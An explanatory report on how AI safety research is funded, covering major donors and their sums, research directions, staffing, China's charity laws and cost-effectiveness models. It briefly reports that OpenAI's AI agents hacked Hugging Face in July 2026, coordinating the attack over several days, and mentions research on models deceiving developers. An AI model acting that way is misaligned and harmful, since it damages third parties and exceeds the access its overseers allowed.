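# What determines which AI safety research gets funding and public attention

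## What is AI safety research, and who pays for it?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of the work falls into two areas. Scientists study how AI models behave, why they fail, and how to train or restrain them, while policy research addresses questions such as which tests developers should have to run before releasing a model. The field was very small until recently. Donors gave it around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion by itself in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

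### Risks and research directions

These harms take several forms. Misalignment means that a system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Misuse means that a person uses a system to cause harm, though the system may work exactly as designed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples in its stock-market prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Accidents are harms that nobody intended, often because a system met conditions its developers had not tested. Concentration of power means that a government, company or small group uses AI to gain control that nobody else can check. Other harms are already occurring. Olson's opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) pointed to errors and damage to users' mental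 health. One event can fit several of these categories. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This was an accident from the company's point of view and misaligned behaviour from a researcher's.

Funders weigh these risks differently. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out ideas unrelated to catastrophic risk in its call for founders of new safety organisations, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from a platform for public grant proposals. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, includes AI's effect on young people in its programme. A total for "AI safety" funding is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the funder counted.

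Researchers work on these problems in several research directions, each with its own methods:

- Interpretability looks inside a model to find out how its internal computations produce its behaviour.
- Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network.
- Training from human feedback has people rate a model's answers, then adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer.
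- AI control designs monitoring and limits that should hold even if a model is trying to cause harm.
- Agent foundations is mathematical theory about how goal-directed systems reason and choose.
- Governance covers laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements.
- Field-building brings people into the subject through courses, fellowships, conferences and shared offices.

Control differs from alignment, the wider effort to make systems follow human intent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes control as preventing a system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and alignment as designing a system that doesn't attempt them.

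These subjects compete for attention as well as money. Public attention is how much the press, voters and politicians notice a subject, and analysts measure it with news coverage, internet searches or polls. Research attention is how much researchers work on a subject, and analysts usually measure it by counting papers or full-time staff. A risk can get heavy news coverage while few researchers study it, and the reverse also happens. Research attention is hard to measure even at a single company. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether each publication by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned safety. It is hard to judge a project's size from a title, and a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers.

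### Who pays, and what they expect in return

Philanthropy is the largest visible source of money outside the AI companies. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Donors of this kind want to reduce the risk and expect no financial return. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained the reasoning to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, by saying that government will not move as fast as philanthropy can and that companies should not be their own regulators. He also sees grantees as experts whom regulators could later hire.

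AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Some of the benefit is commercial, since a model that ignores instructions or helps criminals is a poor product and invites regulation. Safety work can also slow a company down. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

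Company safety budgets are mostly undisclosed. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power among uses. Outsiders rely on proxies such as publication counts or job titles. Olson, working from a rough estimate of staffing in March 2026, wrote that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. These proxies don't show how much companies spend on safety, which could be a large sum. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Two percent of that would roughly match the safety grants that Coefficient, the largest donor in the field, expects to make in the whole year, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it devotes that much to safety.

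Governments want AI that they and their economies can rely on. The UK government presented alignment research as a way to overcome the lack of trust that holds back adoption, and to keep Britain's competitive edge. Its AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and several philanthropies also back the project, so it is not strictly a government programme. Canada's share is small. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects that receive $165,000 each for one year. The UK institute says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

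In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have set up AI Forge, which pays university teams to work on interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the program on the grounds that industry neglects many problems that matter for national security because they have no immediate commercial use. In return, the government expects AI that military and intelligence agencies can trust under pressure. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, according to *AI Forge*. The request described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. A second cycle adds a fourth area, "AI assurance", which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* explains as verifying difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system. DARPA's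 announcements give no total budget.

Start-up investors, who expect a profit, have put $23 billion into 29 new research laboratories, according to a count by The Economist cited in Singh (2026), *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 percent of the laboratories had released anything commercial. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, several times what all the philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. But the company plans only one product, a safe superintelligent system, so the same money also pays for making AI more capable, and counting it as funding for safety research would badly inflate the total.

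### The main outside funders in 2025 and 2026

Published sums for outside funders mix pledges, which are statements of intent, with commitments, which are grants the funder has approved, and payments, which are money that has reached the grantee. Commitments can far exceed payments. Manifund cites a press report that by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Some funders only recommend grants, which other people then pay. The sums below come from Manifund as of 1 November 2026, except those for Coefficient, which come from Coefficient itself.

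| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Scope | Status of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Technical safety, security, field-building | 2025 committed; 2026 expected commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | "AI resilience": model safety, biological and cyber defence, young people | Estimate; over $130M in grants near completion in June, no list published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | AI safety grants by donors it advises | 2025 directed to grantees; 2026 a target from a page since removed |
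| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems; 2026 sum includes other causes | 2026 planned |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Safety and governance, mainly in Asia and Europe | Planned; over $60M mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M | $63M | Mostly existential risk from AI | Recommended; 2026 main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M | First round of a pooled fund | Expected; no results published |
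| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Urgent gaps in the field | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic safety research | 2025 announced; 2026 estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11M | Small grants in AI safety and biosecurity | Projected from $9M given by November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | Individuals and young organisations | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |

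Coefficient's reported totals don't match its public grants database. Coefficient says it committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund added up two of the funds in the database and got $409 million for 2025, with $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. The totals differ partly because neither fund fits Coefficient's category, and partly because Coefficient adds older grants late and seems to move some between years or categories. The 2025 total for the second fund fell by $12 million within two weeks.

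The database also has gaps, and for 2026 they are large. It lacks a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. By mid-October it listed about $287 million for 2026 under the two funds, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving reports committing in August alone. The database is useful for seeing who received a grant, but Coefficient's own totals are a better guide to the size of the budget.

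By either count, the funding is concentrated. Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of the 2025 giving by the funders on Manifund's full list, which also includes two smaller funds. Its expected share for 2026 is a little over half, or about 62 percent excluding the OpenAI Foundation's unlisted grants. These shares are rough because some money passes through more than one funder and is counted twice. They also understate how much of the money comes from a few people. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and the other $34 million comes from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had long been the fund's only backer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the industry would shrink several budgets at once.

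Spending on AI safety research has grown steeply. An estimate based on Open Philanthropy's grants put worldwide spending in 2019 at roughly $40 million, counting money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In 2025, Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million over five months for a single call for technical proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Coefficient's expected total for 2026 is about 25 times the 2019 figure, though the two do not cover quite the same work. Part of the increase comes from multi-year grants. Redwood's money is for two years and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI is for three, so some of what Coefficient commits in 2026 will pay for work in later years.

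### Why funding stays scarce while the money grows

Funders still reject most applications. The Alignment Project received more than 800 and funded 60. A smaller fund hosted by Manifund, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals to focus on the work it considers most important.

One cause is a shortage of people to read proposals. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. Manifund estimates that 75 of Coefficient's staff work on AI safety, counting a share of those in operations and communications, which comes to more than $13 million per person in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another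 year. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and both want to attract grantmakers, so they have some reason to stress the shortage, but the ratio of dollars to staff suggests it is real.

Skilled researchers are also scarce. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, recalled that when the organisation looked for technical projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to start. Building research teams takes time, even with funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes one nonprofit's plan to use its 2025 commitments to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over a year. Nonprofits must also compete with AI companies for the same people, so Coefficient encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries. Berger says government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

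Experiments on large models also need expensive chips, so a university group whose grant covers salaries may still be unable to run them. Funders have begun to give computing power directly. The Alignment Project can add cloud computing to its grants. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

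AI safety research may get much more money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge is to charity in general, and how much will go to AI safety is unknown. Many of the company's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient is helping its grantees expand now partly because more money may be coming, and an organisation needs time to hire and plan before it can use a bigger budget well.

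## Which risks and kinds of research get the most money?

Funders seldom publish their spending by type of risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for money in 2025 to classify the funding, and put 86 percent of the total under AI and 7 percent under biological risk. It doesn't separate misalignment from misuse or accidents. Coefficient Giving has a separate biosecurity programme, which grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Part of that money presumably goes towards guarding against people who would use AI to design a pathogen, so AI safety totals leave out some of the spending on AI misuse. Research directions are easier to count, because a grant or a paper usually names its method.

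### What the grant records show

A genealogy of AI safety, published as a dataset in July 2026, sorts grants by research direction. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, milestone papers and the founding of organisations. Its compiler drew these from funders' announcements, tax filings, government pages and earlier histories of the field, and tagged each with a year, an actor, a research direction, a sum of money, a source and a degree of confidence.

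The compiler counted papers separately, by searching arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before publication, for phrases typical of each of 23 research directions. The phrases for interpretability included "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders". Dropping the word "interpretability" as a search term on its own cut the count severalfold, because it matched so much ordinary machine-learning research.

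The dataset lists about $764 million in grants. The largest share, $326 million, went to field-building. Evaluations received about $97 million and interpretability about $1 million, although the number of interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

To measure the mismatch between grants and papers, the compiler calculated the average number of papers per grant dollar, then multiplied that average by each direction's grants to get the number of papers expected from that direction. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected. There were fewer papers than expected in governance, agent foundations, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

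When the recorded sum is small, missing records can change a ratio like this a lot. About $37 million more in grants, spread over more than a decade, would bring interpretability's ratio down to the average.

### How missing grants and broad categories create a gap

The dataset could easily be missing that much money. The $764 million comes from only 79 entries, some of which are a fund's total for a whole year. Manifund counted 226 grants in 2025 alone from the two Coefficient funds closest to AI safety. For 2024 to mid-2026, the dataset itemises about $335 million from all funders, including governments, which is less than the $351 million Coefficient reports committing in 2025. The gap is visible in the dataset, which lists $177 million in itemised grants for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, alongside annual totals that add up to about $305 million. Only the itemised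 grants enter the comparison between directions.

About $84 million of the recorded money is not classified by research direction, including grants for technical safety in general. If $10 million of that paid for interpretability, interpretability's total would rise more than tenfold.

The evaluations figure has the opposite problem, because about $76 million of the $97 million comes from the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, all of which the compiler filed under evaluations. Canada's budget is about $36 million and covers five years, some of them still to come. Without these four budgets, evaluations would have about $21 million, which is still far more than interpretability. The compiler counted the £100 million that Britain gave its AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, as field-building, though much of the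 institute's work is testing models. Moving that entry to evaluations would more than double the $97 million total.

The dataset also leaves out companies' spending on their own research, and this matters most for interpretability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, in a single round. The compiler recorded that sum separately from the grants. A reader who sees only the $1 million in grants could conclude that almost nobody funds this work.

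Most AI safety papers do not come from people who receive safety grants. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a full text to check, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on a prepared list. The check misses perhaps a tenth of such links, but most of the growth clearly comes from researchers outside the field's usual institutions. Dividing the number of safety papers by grant funding therefore does not measure how much grant recipients produce.

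Interpretability is nevertheless the most common subject of conference papers on safety, accounting for 28 percent of 657 papers over eight years. (The genealogy also covers 657 papers, but those are preprints from a single year.) These figures suggest that researchers do a lot of interpretability work and that philanthropy pays for a modest part of it. Neither count shows whether interpretability needs more money.

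### Where the researchers are

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, because a researcher counts the same whoever pays the salary. The main source is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists papers, researchers, funders and, where possible, a rough number of full-time staff for each line of work. The review uses only public information, with about two hours spent on each entry, and leaves out policy, misuse and AI rights. Coefficient Giving, one of the funders named most often in the review, paid for it.

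The table below sets the review's figures beside the conference count. The categories don't match exactly, and one person can appear under several directions.

| Direction | Full-time staff, 2025 | Papers listed in the review | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models towards preferred behaviour | over 500 | 18 | 457 |
| Interpretability | 100–200 on reverse engineering alone | 33 on reverse engineering | 657 |
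| Evaluations of dangerous or general capabilities | 100 or more | 34 | 55 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 | 9 |
| Multi-agent safety | 10 on theory, 10–15 on tools | 24 | 45 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | 10 | 27 |
| AI welfare | outside the review's scope | outside the review's scope | 2 |

Training has the most staff because every company that sells a model needs it. Most of the industry pays for what Arb Research calls "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model until its answers are closer to what people want. The estimate of over 500 people is loose because it includes the teams that finish models before release, and much of their work makes the product more useful as well as safer. A stricter definition of safety research would exclude many of them and make the field much smaller.

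Interpretability is well staffed partly because researchers can start with few resources. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for looking inside its open models, and Anthropic published its software for tracing how a model reaches an answer. A doctoral student can use either without access to a company's best system. The work also suits academic careers, since a finding about one small model can make a complete paper. The staffing estimate is another check on the genealogy's $1 million figure. If 100 people earned $100,000 each, which is low for this profession, their pay would total $10 million a year.

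Evaluations attract staff because companies need the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and governments need them to judge whether it could, for example, help someone attack a power grid. The law adds to this demand, and the review lists a European code of practice and a California statute, SB 53, among the leading companies' obligations. Few of the results become conference papers, and many appear instead in the documents that companies publish with a new model or in reports by government institutes, so a count of papers understates the amount of evaluation work.

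Agent foundations has few researchers for nearly the opposite reasons. They use mathematics to ask, for instance, how a system could rewrite its own code without changing its goals. Companies don't need the answer for their next products, and experiments on current models wouldn't settle it. Donors have little besides a researcher's reputation to judge such work by. The review gives no staff total for the field, but the closest programmes it lists are tiny. One, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has three people, and most other theoretical programmes have between one and ten.

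Multi-agent research studies how many AI systems interact. They might collude or drive each other into a harmful contest, even if each behaves well when tested alone. Developers mostly test one model at a time, and no single company is responsible for a failure that involves several companies' systems. Funding comes from a handful of sources, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic. Having so few people work on this looks harder to justify since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days.

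AI welfare concerns whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. Many funders don't regard this as safety research, because the possible harm is to the AI system. Researchers also have no agreed test for whether a system can suffer, which makes progress hard to show. Arb Research excludes AI rights but lists a model welfare team at Anthropic under Kyle Fish. Manifund names two outside sources of money, Macroscopic and a Digital Minds Fund at Longview Philanthropy. Only two of the 2,328 conference papers are on the subject. That count somewhat understates the work, since philosophers publish elsewhere, but the field would probably still be small if their papers were included.

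AI control has nine conference papers, yet the genealogy records about $32 million in grants to Redwood Research between 2021 and 2023, before Coefficient's much larger grant in 2026. This gap doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong, because the money pays for a few specialist teams that publish much of their work as preprints and online posts.

### How directions rise, merge into ordinary practice or lose support

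The ranking of research directions has changed several times. In the genealogy, philosophy and strategy make up 67 percent of recorded events up to 2013 and 6 percent from 2024 onwards, while technical work grows to about 60 percent. These shares partly reflect what the compiler could find, since recent years have far better records. Among the conference papers, adversarial robustness, which tries to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model, was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability passed it in 2023.

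Some research directions grow because new kinds of systems give researchers something to test. Researchers could only imagine a language model deceiving its developers until models became capable enough to test for this in experiments. New institutions can also lead to growth. The genealogy lists no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024, and nearly all of the $97 million falls in 2024 and 2025, soon after governments began to set up testing institutes. By contrast, funding for control came well before most of the papers. Donors backed Redwood from 2021, two years before it had a formal research programme on control.

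Training from human feedback began as a safety proposal and is now a standard step in building commercial models. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed that people could teach a system a task by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training. Companies later adopted the method after finding that it turned a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In the genealogy, the number of papers on it and closely related methods rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, partly because the search terms are broad.

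Once companies pay for a method to build their products, donors have little reason to fund it. The genealogy lists no itemised grants for preference training, although this direction probably employs more people than any other. Donors can see this as a success, since the work continues at the companies' expense. But engineers who use a method every day have less reason to look for cases where it fails, and the review includes criticism that preference training may teach a model to give answers its raters like without making it trustworthy.

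Other directions lose support while their problems remain unsolved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) led the mathematical study of agents from 2013. As large neural networks came to dominate AI, donors became less willing to pay for theory that had little to do with them. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main centers for broad thinking about long-term risk, closed the same year. A small direction can depend so heavily on one institution that when the institution changes its plans, the research itself seems to have been judged not worth pursuing.

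A method can also lose support while the wider research direction keeps growing. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which a person can recognise, such as one for a particular city. They were the most common subject among the interpretability papers in the 2025 review, with 44 papers. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already reported poor results from using them on practical tasks and had given them lower priority. Some of its researchers now argue for simpler tools aimed at specific safety problems. A funder judging the method by its number of papers would have seen it at its most popular just as one of the leading teams was moving away from it.

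A neglected direction can recover quickly when a large donor changes its mind. The review estimated that five to ten people were working on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. Geoffrey Irving was one of them. Coefficient Giving has since made its largest AI safety grant ever to Irving's new organisation, Resolution, for "rigorous alignment research". Coefficient also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after their first conversation. Neither grant revives agent foundations as MIRI practised it, but together they suggest that donors have not given up on theory. The genealogy stops in June 2026 and includes neither grant.

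### Why China has little independent safety research

In the United States and Britain, a donor who believes in a neglected line of research can pay for it. China has many wealthy people and a growing number of safety researchers, but almost no private money reaches those researchers. Nick Corvino, in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money" and that the main obstacle is material rather than ideological.

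Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023. Charities in the United States received $557 billion, 27 times as much, though American billionaires are only about four times as rich in total as Chinese ones. Companies supply 77 percent of donations in China, while individuals supply 67 percent in the United States. Individual donors matter for unusual causes because one convinced person can fund an idea that a company's board would never approve, as Jaan Tallinn did with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

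Two laws shape the system. The Charity Law took effect in September 2016 and a law on foreign nonprofits followed in January 2017, according to ChinaFile's *How are NGOs in China Faring under the New Law?* (2017). The Charity Law required charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, as EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports. Donors can still support approved causes, and health and education together receive more than 60 percent of the money. The system is a poor fit for groups that want to criticise government policy on AI or study dangers that officials have not yet recognised.

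The second law probably does more to limit AI safety research, since most of the field's donors are foreign. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or run a temporary project with a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Public-security authorities oversee the arrangement. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad before the law and the same share from domestic sources in the years after it. Coefficient Giving could not build up a group of grantees in China as it has in Berkeley or London. One group that works on links with Chinese researchers chose to base itself in Singapore, explaining in Manifund's *AI safety bridge in China seed funding* that the government tightly controls nonprofits on the mainland.

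Safety research in China has grown inside universities and state-backed institutes. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months, and 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the subject, counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, when it listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, which has government backing, helped write about one paper in ten. It also builds its own language models, so safety competes with other work for its budget. In February 2025 China launched what it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It has no separate budget or staff and is a network of people who already work at places such as Tsinghua University.

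Beliefs about risk differ too, and they affect what the state funds. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social harms, such as a chatbot saying the wrong thing about Taiwan, than about human extinction. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. But Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found growing evidence that leading Chinese scientists share Western fears of catastrophe and that the concern had begun to reach senior officials.

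Universities produce more AI safety papers every year, which suggests that a lack of concern isn't the main reason independent groups are so scarce. The laws better explain why the work stays inside large institutions, but they don't explain everything. A Chinese billionaire worried about the risks could lawfully pay for a university laboratory, and scientific research already receives about a tenth of donations. The published figures have no category for AI safety, so nobody knows how many donors fund it this way.

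Businesses fill part of the funding gap, but they do the work their customers will pay for. A company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing opinion must first file with the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* says the filing includes a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and a long series of sensitive questions that the model must answer or refuse correctly. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, and small firms now sell help with the process, some of them on the shopping site Taobao. The filing rules lead companies to pay for a good deal of testing, mostly for forbidden content, but give nobody a reason to study whether a future system might deceive its developers.

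The large developers may do some of that work themselves. In October 2026, Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was hiring ten researchers for a new team on alignment and preparation for severe risks, according to The News' *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed said the team would have computing power comparable to that of the groups building its most advanced models. No independent Chinese group could currently afford that much computing power.

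## Can funders calculate which safety research does the most good per dollar?

Counts of grants, papers and staff describe where resources have already gone. A donor deciding where to give next needs an estimate of cost-effectiveness, which in AI safety means the fall in the probability of harm, times the size of the harm, divided by the cost:

cost-effectiveness = (fall in probability of harm × size of harm) ÷ cost

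Suppose a $2 million project lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.01 percentage points. On average, it prevents 100 deaths at $20,000 each. A donor could compare that figure with the one for another AI project or a malaria charity. The grant application lists the project's cost, and people can at least argue about the size of the disaster, but nobody can look up how much the project lowers the risk.

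### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders split the estimate into parts that are easier to judge. Holden Karnofsky developed the usual method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses that version, which consists of three ratios:

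- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. In AI safety, the problem is the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability is 10 percent, work that solves a tenth of the problem lowers it by one percentage point. The good done is then one percent of the harm the catastrophe would cause.

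Neglectedness is the easiest ratio to measure, because it depends only on how much the field already spends. An extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a field that spends $10 million a year and a 0.1 percent increase for one that spends $1 billion. Importance depends on facts and also on values, such as how much weight a donor gives to people who aren't born yet. Tractability is usually the hardest to measure, because it requires forecasting what researchers would achieve with more money.

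These quantities vary so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores each one on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. It recommends using the totals to compare problems and puts little weight on them as absolute estimates. Even the comparisons depend on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria looks more cost-effective than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. A supporter of one research direction could make it look better in the same way, by defining it narrowly and comparing it with the whole of AI safety.

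A low budget is also ambiguous, because donors may have overlooked an area or examined it and found little worth funding. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives this ratio too much weight. By contrast, Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that if the problems people analyse differ in tractability by a factor of only 100 to 1,000, importance and neglectedness will settle most comparisons. Kwa assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem, which isn't always true. A team that needs $50 million of computing power before it can run its main experiment gets much less from the first $10 million than from the last. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed a replacement for neglectedness that can handle such cases.

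### How the value of a dollar changes as the field grows

Estimates of this kind often assume that each doubling of spending brings equal gains, and some evidence supports this. Cotton-Barratt argued that a field with many separate problems tends to behave this way because people solve the cheapest and most valuable ones first. American drug approvals have grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which is what equal gains per doubling would produce.

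As a purely hypothetical example, if each doubling of spending on AI safety cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, an extra $1 million would cut it by log₂((R + 1) ÷ R) points, where R is the field's current spending in millions of dollars. That is about 0.0072 points when the field spends $200 million and about 0.00096 points when it spends $1.5 billion. The extra million would do less than a seventh as much good in the larger field, even if the research were just as competent.

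The size of this fall depends on the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic rule early in a field's life and lower near its end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors to young fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If AI safety still follows a square-root curve, the same growth in spending would cut the value of an extra dollar by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 7.5. Nobody has good enough data to say which curve fits AI safety.

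Expecting very powerful AI to arrive sooner could offset much of the fall. Suppose each doubling of the field's total spending before that date cuts the risk by one point. With 20 years left and spending of $200 million a year, the total is $4 billion, and an extra $1 million cuts the risk by about 0.00036 points. With three years left and spending of $1.5 billion a year, the total is $4.5 billion, and an extra $1 million cuts the risk by about 0.00032 points. Annual spending is more than seven times higher in the second case, but the value of the extra million is only about a tenth lower.

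This example treats money as equally useful in every year, so it overstates how much a dollar achieves under the short timeline. Some research takes a long time regardless of funding, and a student who starts a doctorate now would finish too late to help if only three years remain. Shorter timelines therefore favour work that produces results quickly, and they may lower the value of training programmes even while they raise the value of a typical dollar.

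### Attempts to fill in the numbers

The most ambitious estimate is of how much society should spend in total. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

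Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, then built a model in which a country chooses between consuming its income and spending some of it to make extinction less likely. In the main case:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Only people alive today count.

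The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best spending level rises to 16.9 percent if the danger arrives after five years and falls to 10.2 percent if it arrives after 20. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main result from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

Because the inputs were uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The risk, for example, ranged from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than 100 times what the main outside funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

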